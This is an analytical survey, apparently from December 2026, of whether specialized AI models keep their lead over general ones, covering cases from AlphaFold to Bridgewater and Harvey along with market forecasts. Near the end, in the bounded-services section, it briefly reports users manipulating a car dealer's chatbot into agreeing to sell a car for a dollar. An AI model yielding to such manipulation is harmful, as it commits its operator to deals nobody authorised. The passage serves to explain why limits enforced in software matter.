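A general model can also get around its weakness at chess by writing software. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes chess programs that general coding agents wrote, the best of which reached about 2,096 points. An agent with computer access could do far better by running Stockfish, which is free.

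### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of the chain. It first looks up related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across these proteins, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. The network keeps a table of all pairs of positions and revises it many times. It can use geometry to do this, since position A can't be far from position C if both are close to position B. Finally, it converts the table into coordinates for the atoms.

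In the CASP contest, entrants predict newly measured protein structures that the organizers keep secret until the predictions are in. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2's typical error was just under one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entrant.

Frontier language models have hardly been tested on protein structure prediction, and none was a serious entrant in CASP in 2024. A protein with 300 amino acids has about 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen, so a model would have to write about 7,200 coordinates that all fit together. A five-degree error in one angle of the chain moves a part of the protein 50 ångströms away by more than four ångströms.

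AlphaFold's lead over language models may come mostly from its data and less from its narrow design. The closest evidence is that Intern-S1-Pro, a general model trained on biological data, far outscored Gemini 3 Pro on the Shanghai AI Laboratory's biology tasks. In 2025, researchers at Apple built SimpleFold almost entirely from standard transformer parts, and it did nearly as well as AlphaFold 2 on common tests. They trained it largely on millions of structures that earlier specialized models had predicted.

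General systems already use AlphaFold as a tool. Google's AI co-scientist, a research assistant built on Gemini in 2025, can call AlphaFold when a project involves proteins.

### Weather forecasting

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. It repeats this step 40 times, using its own predictions as input, to produce a ten-day forecast. DeepMind trained it on 39 years of reconstructed weather records. In DeepMind's tests, it was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. It needed less than a minute on one TPU, whereas the physics-based forecast requires a supercomputer.

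A language model can't be tested the same way because the input is too large. GraphCast tracks 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, at about 1.04 million points around the globe. That makes about 236 million numbers for a single moment, while frontier language models typically accept around a million tokens. A language model could be asked for tomorrow's temperature in Oslo, but it would most likely look up a forecast. In November 2025 Google began using its newer specialized model, WeatherNext 2, for the forecasts in its Gemini assistant.

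GraphCast outperformed the physics-based forecast, which fits Sutton's bitter lesson. Scientists had spent decades writing equations for clouds, radiation and turbulence, while GraphCast learned to predict the weather from data. It still depends on physics-based software to turn scattered observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. Weather models are also getting broader. Microsoft trained Aurora, published in 2025, on many kinds of atmospheric data, then fine-tuned it for air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. In all three, it beat the forecasts that agencies were using.

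### Data in tables

Tables are difficult for general models because every table has its own columns. The number 40 means different things under "age" and "income in thousands". For years the best way to make predictions from a table was usually to train a few hundred small decision trees on it, each correcting the errors of the ones before. After learning from millions of artificial tables, recent tabular foundation models can make predictions about a new table without further training.

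In *One Table, Many Queries*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 46 methods on 56 datasets in November 2026. They compared single generalists with portfolios of specialists. They define a generalist as a model that can predict one column of a table from the others, fill in missing values and generate artificial records, none of which requires language.

Whether generalists or specialists did better depended on the measure. Suppose a bank wants artificial loan records to share without exposing its customers. The records are useful if a program trained on them can predict defaults by real customers, and faithful if their statistics match those of the real records. Some generalists beat the portfolios on usefulness, but specialists kept their lead on fidelity. Methods that ranked high on fidelity tended to rank lower at sorting records into categories, so it may be hard to find one method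 that is best at both.

Wang and colleagues also measured transfer directly by training five types of model on every combination of the three jobs, with five datasets and three repetitions, for a total of 525 runs. Models gained most from training on the job they would be tested on. Learning to generate records usually helped with the other two jobs, but the benefits of different jobs overlapped, and the results varied between types of model. The experiment gives general training some support, though less than its advocates might hope. Several of the researchers, including Wang, work for StableAI, a company that develops general models for tables.

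### Medical images

Many eye specialists assumed that a model for retinal images should first train on retinal images. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues tested this on four tasks in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025). They compared RETFound, a 303-million-parameter model trained on retinal images, with competitors that included models about a tenth of its size trained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs. They fine-tuned every model on each task.

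RETFound came first on only one of the four tasks, grading diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) into five levels of severity, where it got 71.15% right. The small models were good enough on the other three.

| Task | Best small model, from ordinary photos | Best RETFound model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight classes of retinal scan | 97.96% | 97.29% |
| Swelling of the central retina, three grades | 99.24% | 99.06% |

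The difference in the second row is negligible, at most four images in a dataset of 2,264. The study also reports each model's best validation result during training, which tends to inflate all the scores. But a model ten times as large should have done visibly better if retinal pretraining were essential. The pretraining seems to have mattered only where the differences between classes were subtle and the severe grades were rare.

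The study compares two starting points for building specialized models, and it included no frontier model. The best evidence on how specialized models compare with frontier models is still MedGemma's lead over much larger general models.

Most of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized are narrow products. The FDA's list had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, about three quarters of them in radiology. A typical device looks for one condition, such as a brain bleed, and alerts a doctor. At the end of 2024, the FDA had not authorized any large language model as a medical device.

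The approval process explains much of this. A manufacturer must show that its device works for a stated purpose, usually by comparing it with a device already on sale. If testing one finding takes 300 scans, testing a model that reports 50 findings could take 15,000, and a model that answers any question about any scan has no complete list of findings to test. The number of approved narrow devices is therefore poor evidence that narrow models read scans better. Companies can also put a broad model inside a narrow product. In 2025 the FDA cleared a rib fracture detector that the Israeli company Aidoc built on a foundation model for medical scans.

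### Bridgewater's private judgments

The hedge fund Bridgewater receives more articles, reports and emails than its investors can read. In June 2026 the fund and Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, described a model that sorts them. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* covers six tasks. Three involve deciding whether a news article is relevant to a senior investor, a central bank document to the direction of interest rates, and a research document to a particular question. The other three involve separating new content from boilerplate in reports and emails.

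The investors made these judgments easily but struggled to explain them. For example, they considered an article about Donald Trump's threat of new tariffs on China relevant, but not one about his claim to Greenland, although both concern geopolitics. With a simple description of each task, frontier models got about 50% of the answers right. Detailed instructions from the fund's experts raised their accuracy to the mid-70s. The best model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT-5.5, reached 78.2%. The investors wanted at least 80% before they would rely on a system every day.

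Bridgewater then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, a general model from Alibaba. It started with labels from outside contractors, many of which turned out to be wrong. To save its experts' time, the fund used this procedure:

1. It trained a model on the contractors' labels.
2. It ran the model on the same documents and picked out those where the model disagreed with the label. Either the label was wrong or the case was difficult.
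3. Its investors labeled only these documents again.

Training on the improved labels with a standard form of reinforcement learning raised Qwen's accuracy from 44.8% to 73.5%, still below GPT-5.5 with good instructions. Several changes to the training raised it to 84.7%, with about 30% fewer errors than GPT-5.5. One was to train on a batch from each task in turn. Mixing all six tasks in every batch lowered accuracy by about 12 points, which suggests that the tasks interfered with each other. The finished model was also 13.8 times cheaper to run per task.

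Both companies have an interest in this result and ran the tests themselves, so the comparison is not independent, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out. Thinking Machines makes its money from Tinker, which Bridgewater used for the training, and Fortune (2026) names the fund as a customer. The comparison was also uneven, because Qwen trained on the investors' labels while the frontier models only got instructions. It is still reasonable for a buyer, since Bridgewater could not have trained GPT-5.5 the same way on its own computers, but it can't separate the value of the labels from that of specialization.

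The 84.7% is the share of answers that agreed with Bridgewater's own investors. Another fund might disagree about what is worth reading, so a better general model would not necessarily give the same answers. This makes the lead more durable than BloombergGPT's. Much of the information about companies and markets in Bloomberg's private documents was available elsewhere, whereas Bridgewater trained its model on decisions it had never published.

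According to PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT*, the researchers left open whether the specialized model's lead will last as company filings and central bank language change. They argue that newer general models improve slowly at these tasks, and cite GPT-5.4, which cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was barely more accurate. They ran their test before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In its own version of the report, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater says it aims to go beyond narrow tasks and build an artificial investor that can do everything its human investors do.

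### Harvey's legal models

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, scrapped a custom legal model in 2025 after general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic beat it on Harvey's own test, according to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*.

In 2026 Harvey tried again with Fireworks, which sells a platform for training and running models. They used Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a collection of 1,250 tasks like those a law firm partner might assign. Each task averages about 60 criteria, and a model must meet all of them to complete it. Claude Opus 4.7 met 91% of the criteria but completed 14 of 100 tasks.

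The companies ran Kimi K2.6, a cheaper Chinese model, on tasks from the benchmark, kept its good answers and trained it on them. It then completed 15 tasks in a separate set of 100, up from 11 before the training.

| System | Tasks completed (of 100) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | $75 |
| Kimi K2.6 after legal training | 15 | $84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | $954 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | $560 |
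| GLM 5.1 | 12 | $121 |
| GLM 5.1, with Opus 4.7 as an adviser | 18 | $368 |

The trained model beat Opus by one task out of 100, which is far too small a margin to show that it was better. The result on cost is more solid, since the trained model cost about one eleventh as much as Opus. But the highest score came from two general models working together, without any legal training. GLM 5.1, another Chinese model, did the work and consulted Opus when it got stuck, a little less than once per task.

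The tie did not last, according to Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) in *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic. They report that Anthropic had released a newer Opus a few days before Harvey's results came out, and that this model retook the lead on the same test. They add that earlier claims of parity with frontier models often meant parity with the previous generation. They expect Bridgewater's advantage to last longer because outside models can't access its private knowledge.

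Harvey's next model, Tenet, came out in August. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes two months of reinforcement learning on about 150 Nvidia chips, starting from the newer Kimi K3. Tenet completed almost twice as many of the benchmark's tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points, and came second overall. It came first on a separate contract test, where it beat Kimi K3 by two points, or one task out of 50. It also did much better than Kimi K3 on legal tests from other companies that it had not trained on, so its improvement was not limited to one benchmark.

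Harvey trained Tenet on public, synthetic and specially commissioned material, without any customer data. A frontier laboratory could obtain the same kinds of material, so Tenet is at greater risk than Bridgewater's model of being overtaken by the next general model. At $5 per chip-hour, training Tenet would have cost about $1.1 million. If Tenet saved $8.70 per task, the amount saved in the first experiment, Harvey would need about 124,000 tasks to recover that cost.

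### Conditions that favor specialists

| Case | What favors the specialist | Has a general model taken the same test? | Does a general model use the specialist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Speed of search | Yes, and it is far behind | It can, by running Stockfish |
| Protein structure | Unusual data | Hardly | Yes |
| Weather | Unusual data; deadlines | Hardly | Yes |
| Tables | Unusual data | Yes, but not a language model | Not tested |
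| Retinal images | Subtle differences, on one task of four | Not a frontier model | Not tested |
| Authorized medical devices | Regulation | Seldom | Seldom |
| Bridgewater | Private judgments; cost | Yes, 6.5 points behind | Not tested |
| Harvey | Cost | Yes, about level at first | No; a cheap general model consults a frontier one |

No single condition explains all of these leads. Chess data is public and common, with millions of games on the web, but language models are too slow. A language model writes perhaps a hundred tokens per second, while Stockfish searches hundreds of millions of positions in the same time. Self-driving services also have to react within a fraction of a second, and they need permission from regulators.

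Unusual data gives a specialized system an advantage only until the developer of a general model includes that data in training, as the Shanghai laboratory did with biology. This may take a long time for AlphaFold and GraphCast, because general models can call them as tools and developers would gain little by replacing them. When a general model calls a specialized system, the specialized system still does the task, but the user interacts only with the general model.

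The low cost of specialized systems is an advantage for high-volume work, but general models are getting cheaper too. On ChessBenchLLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $3.95 a game, while Gemini 4 Carbon, released nine months later and rated slightly higher, cost about $0.35. Regulation keeps products narrow but has much less effect on the models inside them.

A company's private judgments seem to be the most durable protection for a specialized system's lead, as long as the company keeps them private and people keep disagreeing about the right answer. The only evidence for this so far is one test at one hedge fund. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor report that AI companies are hiring professionals to supply this kind of expertise for training, which could weaken the protection wherever experts at different firms would give similar answers.

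### Verdicts

| Author and date | Claim and level | Horizon | Measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isztl and colleagues, 2025 | Small models from general pretraining will match large retinal ones on most tasks (model) | None | Accuracy on four retinal tasks | Held on three of four |
| Fireworks and Harvey, 2026 | Cheap open models with legal training can reach frontier quality at lower cost (model) | None | Completed tasks and cost on the Legal Agent Benchmark | Held on cost; on quality, held only against models that were about to be replaced |
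| Bridgewater and Thinking Machines, 2026 | Models tuned to one organization's needs will outperform frontier models (model) | None | Agreement with the organization's experts | Still open; correct in the companies' own test |
| Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor, 2026 | A lead that rests on private knowledge may last longer than other specialists' leads (model) | None | Repeated tests against newer general models | Still open |

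## Current forecasts of AI as bounded services

Bridgewater and Harvey each took a general model and trained it for one kind of work. Several forecasters expect this to become the normal way to use AI, with narrow systems doing most of the work and large general models the rest. Their forecasts were still unresolved in December 2026, but the theory behind them and early usage data already give some basis for judging them.

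### Gartner's 2027 deadline

Gartner forecast in April 2025 that by the end of 2027 organizations would use small task-specific models at least three times as much as general language models. Gartner analyst Sumit Agarwal attributed the shift to the variety of business tasks and the need for accuracy, and expected companies to sell access to their specialized models, even to competitors. A firm like Bridgewater has a good reason not to sell access, since its lead depends on keeping its judgments private.

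Gartner didn't define "usage volume", and whether the forecast comes true could depend on the definition. A programming request can contain 20,000 tokens, while a request to sort an email might contain 200. If a company sends one programming request to a general model for every 100 emails that a small model sorts, both models process the same number of tokens, but the small one handles 99% of the requests. The forecast also refers to small "AI models", which don't have to be language models. Card companies have run fraud-detection models on billions of payments for years, so if those count, the forecast may already have been true when Gartner made it.

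Gartner (2025) forecast in July that most enterprise generative models would be domain-specific by 2027. Checking this forecast requires a rule for what counts as one model, because a company that adapts one base model for 40 departments could report 40 specialized models or one.

### Small models for agents

Researchers at Nvidia made a broader forecast in June 2025, in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They argue that small models are powerful enough for most of what AI agents do, and easier and cheaper to run. They define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough for one user. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

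Their main reason is that an agent uses only a little of what a large model can do. A travel agent program, for example, might ask the model thousands of times a day to turn a customer's sentence into a date and a destination, always in the same format. The researchers propose replacing the large model in steps:

1. Record the agent's calls to the large model, except its conversations with people.
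2. After collecting 10,000 to 100,000 examples, remove private information.
3. Group similar calls to find recurring tasks.
4. Fine-tune a small model for each task, for instance by training it to imitate the large model's answers.
5. Switch those calls to the small models, and repeat with new data.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates the share of calls that small models could take over in three open-source agents: 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows; and 70% for Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. These estimates are judgments about the kinds of calls each agent makes, and the researchers didn't test them by replacing any models.

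Small differences in reliability add up over a long job. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls and each must succeed. If a large model that is right 99.5% of the time handles every call, the agent finishes 90% of its jobs. If a small model that is right 98.5% of the time handles 12 of the calls instead, the agent finishes 80%. But if the small model costs a twentieth as much per call, the cost of a job falls by 57%, and the cost per finished job by about half. The switch is worthwhile if failures are easy to detect and the job is inexpensive to rerun, as in sorting documents, but not if a failure sends money to the wrong account.

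The researchers estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. The saving is probably smaller against newer designs such as DeepSeek-V3, which uses only about five times as many parameters per token as the small model. The researchers also accept that a large shared service may be cheaper in practice because it stays busy. For example, if a chip costs $2 an hour and a small model on it can process 10 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost $0.20 at full load. If one company's requests keep the chip busy only 5% of the time, a million tokens cost $4, which is more than the price of some general models.

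The researchers declined to give the forecast a deadline. A fair reading is that it fails if small models still handle only a minority of agents' calls after companies have had several years to switch. What counts as "small" will also change as consumer devices improve. If a laptop in 2030 can run a model as broad as the frontier models of 2025, small models could take over agents' calls without being specialized.

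Companies that sell small models make similar forecasts. Edwards (2025), in *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper*, reports that industry insiders expect specialized agents that can run on laptops. Mills (2026), in *Bigger AI models aren't always better*, interviewed Shane Eleniak of the broadband technology company Calix, which plans to introduce models for narrow network tasks in 2027. Eleniak compared these models to a mechanic trained for one kind of repair, rather than a capable generalist with the manuals. He expects a mix of central and local models. Neither article gives figures on use.

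### Proteins and laundry

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026) makes the most general argument for specialization. The paper, co-written by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, states that the system that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry".

They want the field to give up artificial general intelligence as its goal and pursue what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would judge it by how quickly it learns something new. They expect it to acquire broad knowledge through self-supervision and then specialize. In the terms used for AlphaZero, they favor very general methods that produce specialized models.

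Goldfeder and colleagues also agree with Sutton's bitter lesson. They write that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein model, but the model will still benefit from specializing in proteins. These views are consistent because Sutton's lesson concerns methods.

Goldfeder and colleagues forecast that a system asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will not match a specialist at proteins. The forecast would be wrong if one general model equaled AlphaFold's successors at protein prediction and the best specialized robot model at laundry. The laundry half already looks possible, since the general robot model π0.7 folded laundry about as well as its specialized predecessor. But they make an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different inputs to different parts of its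 network. Many large models do this, so a defender of the forecast could count almost any successful general model as a collection of specialists.

### What "AI as Normal Technology" claims

People sometimes group these forecasts with *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In September of that year, they restated its thesis in a guide on their newsletter of the same name. They compare AI to other general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and expect its effects on society to be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing quickly, because companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and institutions have to change. They don't predict that AI's abilities will stop advancing.

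This thesis doesn't require specialized models. It would still hold if a single model could do every office job, provided that organizations took decades to use it. The essay describes a "ladder of generality", according to a review at Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship. On each higher rung, people need less effort to make a computer do a new task, and the move up the ladder is a move away from separately built systems.

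*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes models from products. In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan gave language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to imagine chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI advisers. The writer objected that such an adviser would be close to a general intelligence. If so, it would be a very general model with a limited role, since a person would still have to act on its advice.

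### The no free lunch theorem on eight functions

Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case on the no free lunch theorem. David Wolpert published a version for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, one for optimization in 1997. According to the learning version, if every possible way of assigning yes or no to each input in a finite set is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on inputs they did not see in training.

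An example with three inputs shows why. An engineer wants to predict whether a machine fails (1) or runs (0) at low, medium and high temperature. A learning method is given the results for low and medium and has to predict the result for high. The method "Copy" predicts the same result as at medium temperature, and the method "Reverse" predicts the opposite.

| Low | Medium | High | Correct method |
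|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Copy |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Reverse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Reverse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Copy |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Copy |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Reverse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Reverse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Copy |

Each method is right in four of the eight cases, and no method can do better, because whatever the results at low and medium temperature, one of the two remaining possibilities has a 0 at high temperature and the other has a 1.

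Now suppose the engineer knows that a machine's behavior changes at most once as it gets hotter. This rules out two rows, 0-1-0 and 1-0-1. Copy is right in four of the remaining six cases and Reverse in two, so this one weak assumption makes Copy twice as accurate as Reverse.

The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible functions, but real tasks have far more structure than most of these. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about a million possible cases and 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible yes-or-no functions, nearly all of which look like coip flips that nobody needs to learn. Averaged over all of them, a method designed for proteins also does no better than guessing, so the theorem doesn't favor specialists. It shows that every successful method relies on assumptions. It doesn't settle how much translation, law and programming have in common, which researchers can learn only by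 measuring transfer.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make the argument in terms of energy, saying that a system that divides a finite amount among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. That is a good objection to a machine meant to do every computable task. But people want a finite number of tasks done, and a system that learns English grammar once can use it in thousands of them.

The theorem has a practical counterpart. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), researchers replaced a small part of the transformer, the fixed curve it applies to numbers inside the network, with a curve learned from one kind of text. This consistently improved performance on that kind of text. Curves learned from Wikipedia also worked on other ordinary language, but those learned from mathematics questions did worse than the standard design on other text. The standard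 transformer is therefore a good compromise between different kinds of text.

The extra data that generality requires may also be limited. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares a specialized language for writing down rules with a more general one. If every rule takes at most *C* times as many bits in the general language, then for a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits, the upper bound on the number of examples needed grows by at most about the same factor. If *C* is 2, a bound of 1,000 examples becomes roughly 2,000, however many irrelevant rules the general language can also express. This result applies only to new cases that resemble the training data. Needing twice as many examples is a trivial problem with web text but a serious one for a hospital with 1,000 labeled scans.

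### Hassabis's reply to LeCun

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disputed LeCun's claim that human intelligence isn't general. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence. He argued that brains are "extremely general" because they can learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

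Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, who plays badly by the standard of chess programs. In their view, people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive what they can't learn.

Each side is partly right. Carlsen's losses to computers show that a general learner can fall short of a specialist at a particular task, but not that general learners are rare or useless, since he can also learn to drive, cook and speak Norwegian. The no free lunch theorem counts against universal intelligence, which Hassabis wasn't defending. But his reply doesn't establish that one trained model will match every specialist, and DeepMind itself built AlphaFold, a specialized system.

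### When tasks compete inside one model

Negative transfer is a better argument for specialists because it concerns real tasks. For example, suppose a model has one adjustable number, *w*, which it gives as its answer. Task A requires the answer 1 and task B requires −1. Training on both pulls *w* in opposite directions until it settles at 0, which is wrong by 1 on each task, whereas two separate models would get both right.

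But the conflict disappears if the model also receives a marker *t*, equal to 1 for task A and −1 for task B, and outputs *w* × *t*. With *w* = 1, it does both tasks perfectly, still with a single adjustable number. The Shanghai laboratory's practice of putting different instructions before scientific and general data works on a similar principle.

Resolving other conflicts requires a larger model. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proved that a model loses accuracy whenever it treats two situations as the same but some task requires different predictions for them. Under the same result, a general model that makes no such mistake on a mixture of tasks matches every specialist on each task.

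Suppose equal numbers of a clinic's patients have flu, a cold or an allergy, and only flu causes a high fever. One task is to predict whether a patient has a high fever. The other is to predict whether an allergy drug will help.

| Patients the model treats as the same | Fever task | Allergy drug task |
|---|---|---|
| None | Perfect | Perfect |
| Cold and allergy | Perfect | Flawed |
| Flu and cold | Flawed | Perfect |
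| Flu and allergy | Flawed | Flawed |

A general model that can distinguish three kinds of patient is as good as both specialists. If it can distinguish only two, it must do worse than a specialist on at least one task. For example, when it merges colds and allergies, its best prediction for those patients on the drug task is 50%. Its penalty is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, for two thirds of the patients and zero for the rest, an average of 0.46. The fever specialist, which also merges colds and allergies, would do just as badly on the drug task.

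Dalla Riva calls this a generalist advantage, but the general model only matches a specialist on the specialist's own task. The theorem also assumes that the model makes perfect use of whatever it can distinguish, and it leaves out the cost of training. Dalla Riva tested the theory on very small transformers, using translations of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and didn't aim to model frontier systems. The result therefore shows that a large enough general model can in principle match every specialist, but not whether building one is worth the money for a company.

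Dalla Riva's framework helps with the exception in Goldfeder and colleagues' forecast. It treats a network that sends different inputs to different internal parts as one general model, because the parameters stay fixed and the input alone determines the path. Separate fine-tuning for each task doesn't count, because it produces different models. This distinction is more useful for scoring forecasts, since a customer of the first kind of system needs only one model.

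In practice, developers often combine general and specialized training. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026), Seto, Ablin and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained models on general text and then trained each further on one field. They developed a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of each kind of training, and used it to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing between the two. This improved results on tests of common knowledge and reasoning.

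### What people use

The largest public study of model use comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 300 models through one connection. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, focusing on the year to November 2025. Open models, which anyone can download, had about a third of all traffic by late 2025. Among them, the share of small models (fewer than 15 billion parameters) fell, while the shares of medium and large models grew.

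That is evidence against the Nvidia forecast, but only for one marketplace. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a blog post by the company Mozilla.ai, objected that people often run small models on their own computers, where OpenRouter doesn't record their use. Aubakirova and colleagues had already made this point and accepted that total use of small models might have grown. The post gives no count of the missing use, and it promotes Mozilla.ai's own tool for tracking it. OpenRouter's data also omit a great deal of general-model use, because many people use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. It is hard to say which omission is larger.

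Size is also a poor measure of specialization. Qwen2.5 Coder, which established the medium category, is a 32-billion-parameter model for programming. Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November, so a model for this one field could serve much of the market. Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models still received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period.

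In 2026, the software company Intercom released its own customer service model, Apex 1.0, which beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at answering support requests, according to *Would you choose one software over another*, a post on the investor Tomasz Tunguz's blog. At one gaming company, the share of requests that the software resolved rose from 68% to 75%, which left 22% fewer for human staff (25 out of 100 instead of 32). According to the post, such leads may be temporary as general models improve, but a shortage of chips would favor smaller, more efficient models.

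### What companies spend

Gartner's figures show spending shifting toward specialized models faster than the firm first expected. The third column below is derived from its July 2026 projection of 2026 spending and growth.

| Spending on generative models | 2024 | 2025, projected in July 2025 | 2025, implied in July 2026 | 2026, projected in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General foundation models | $5.4 billion | $13.1 billion | $11.5 billion | $23.4 billion |
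| Specialized models | $0.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Ratio | 18 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Gartner may have changed its categories between the two years, but spending on specialized models is clearly growing faster than spending on general ones. If both kept growing at their 2026 rates, specialized models would overtake general ones in 2030, but such rapid growth seldom lasts that long. Gartner expected foundation models to remain the largest area of spending "in the coming years".

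These figures don't contradict Gartner's forecast about use, because specialized models could be used more while general models still earned most of the money. For specialized models to have three times the use with about a fifth of the spending, a unit of general use would have to cost roughly 14 times as much. That is within the range the Nvidia researchers gave, and almost exactly the difference Bridgewater reported. A company that runs a free model on its own computers might also add nothing to model spending.

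### One model in many roles

A bounded service performs a defined task within limits of scope, time and resources. Developers can build those limits into a model's parameters by training it narrowly, or impose them from outside with instructions and ordinary software. With the second approach, an online shop could use one general model for three jobs.

| Role | Instructions | Documents and tools | Limit in the shop's software |
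|---|---|---|---|
| Refund clerk | Settle complaints about orders | Order records; a refund tool | No refund above $50 |
| Translator | Translate product reviews | A glossary | No tools; stops after one review |
| Fraud checker | Look for suspicious refunds | The refund log | Can flag a refund but not block it |

A customer writes that an $80 lamp arrived broken. The shop's software starts a copy of the model (a separate session with the same parameters) and gives it the clerk's instructions and the order record. The model requests an $80 refund. The software rejects the request because it is above $50 and passes the case to an employee. When the conversation ends, the software deletes the session's text. A moment later, another copy translates a review and has no information about the lamp.

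The Nvidia researchers describe today's agents in much this way, with prompts that confine a broad model to a small part of its abilities. They conclude that a small fine-tuned model would be enough for each part. But with a broad model, the shop can create a new role in an afternoon by writing instructions instead of collecting 10,000 examples, and switching to a better model improves every role. A small model becomes attractive once a role is stable and busy enough to repay the cost of training.

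The refund clerk also benefits from knowledge outside its job. A customer may write in Portuguese, attach a photograph, or mention that the lamp gave somebody an electric shock. The shop would want a human employee with the same bounded role to understand more than refunds, too.

A service with a limited role can therefore run on a model that is able to do much more, which matters when the limits fail. In December 2023, visitors to a Chevrolet dealer's website got its ChatGPT-based assistant, which was meant to discuss cars, to write computer code and agree to sell a car for a dollar. The $50 limit in the shop's example is stronger than an instruction because the software enforces it whatever the model writes. Copies of one model can also share a weakness, so a forged receipt that fools the refund clerk may also fool the fraud checker.

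Such products resemble Drexler's services from the outside, although he expected largely separate systems behind them. Specialization can also move out of the model and into its tools, as when a general model calls AlphaFold. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviews research on nine kinds of data and finds that the apparent disappearance of specialization is often "its relocation". Systems based on language models can match specialized ones in accuracy, but where text alone isn't enough, successful developers tend to add special tokens, outside tools or other structure.

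### The laboratories' own variants

The companies that build frontier models also sell versions for particular fields. Near the end of the OpenRouter study, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, made for programming, had more traffic than any other reasoning model, including Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute its growth partly to competitive pricing and an aggressive launch.

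Specialized variants of general models don't always stay separate. OpenAI released Codex, a version of GPT-3 for programming, in 2021 and withdrew it in March 2023, telling developers to use the general GPT-3.5 instead. DeepSeek merged its chat and programming models in September 2024. But a year later OpenAI released another programming variant, GPT-5-Codex. A laboratory can use a variant to sell an improvement in one field early, then include the same training data in its next general model. This is a problem for smaller companies specializing in that field, because the laboratory can compete with them using both the variant and the general model.

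Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, argues that competing laboratories are turning to models for fields where broad ability isn't enough. One of its examples is a cybersecurity announcement under which only a group of technology companies can see details of software flaws. Restricting access makes the product narrower, but it isn't evidence that the model itself is narrower.

### Verdicts

| Author and date | Claim and level | Horizon | Measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
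|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, April 2025 | Organizations will use small task-specific models at least three times as much as general language models (model) | "By 2027" | Share of use, in requests or tokens | Still open |
| Gartner, July 2025 | More than half of enterprise generative models will be domain-specific (model) | "By 2027" | Number of models in use | Still open |
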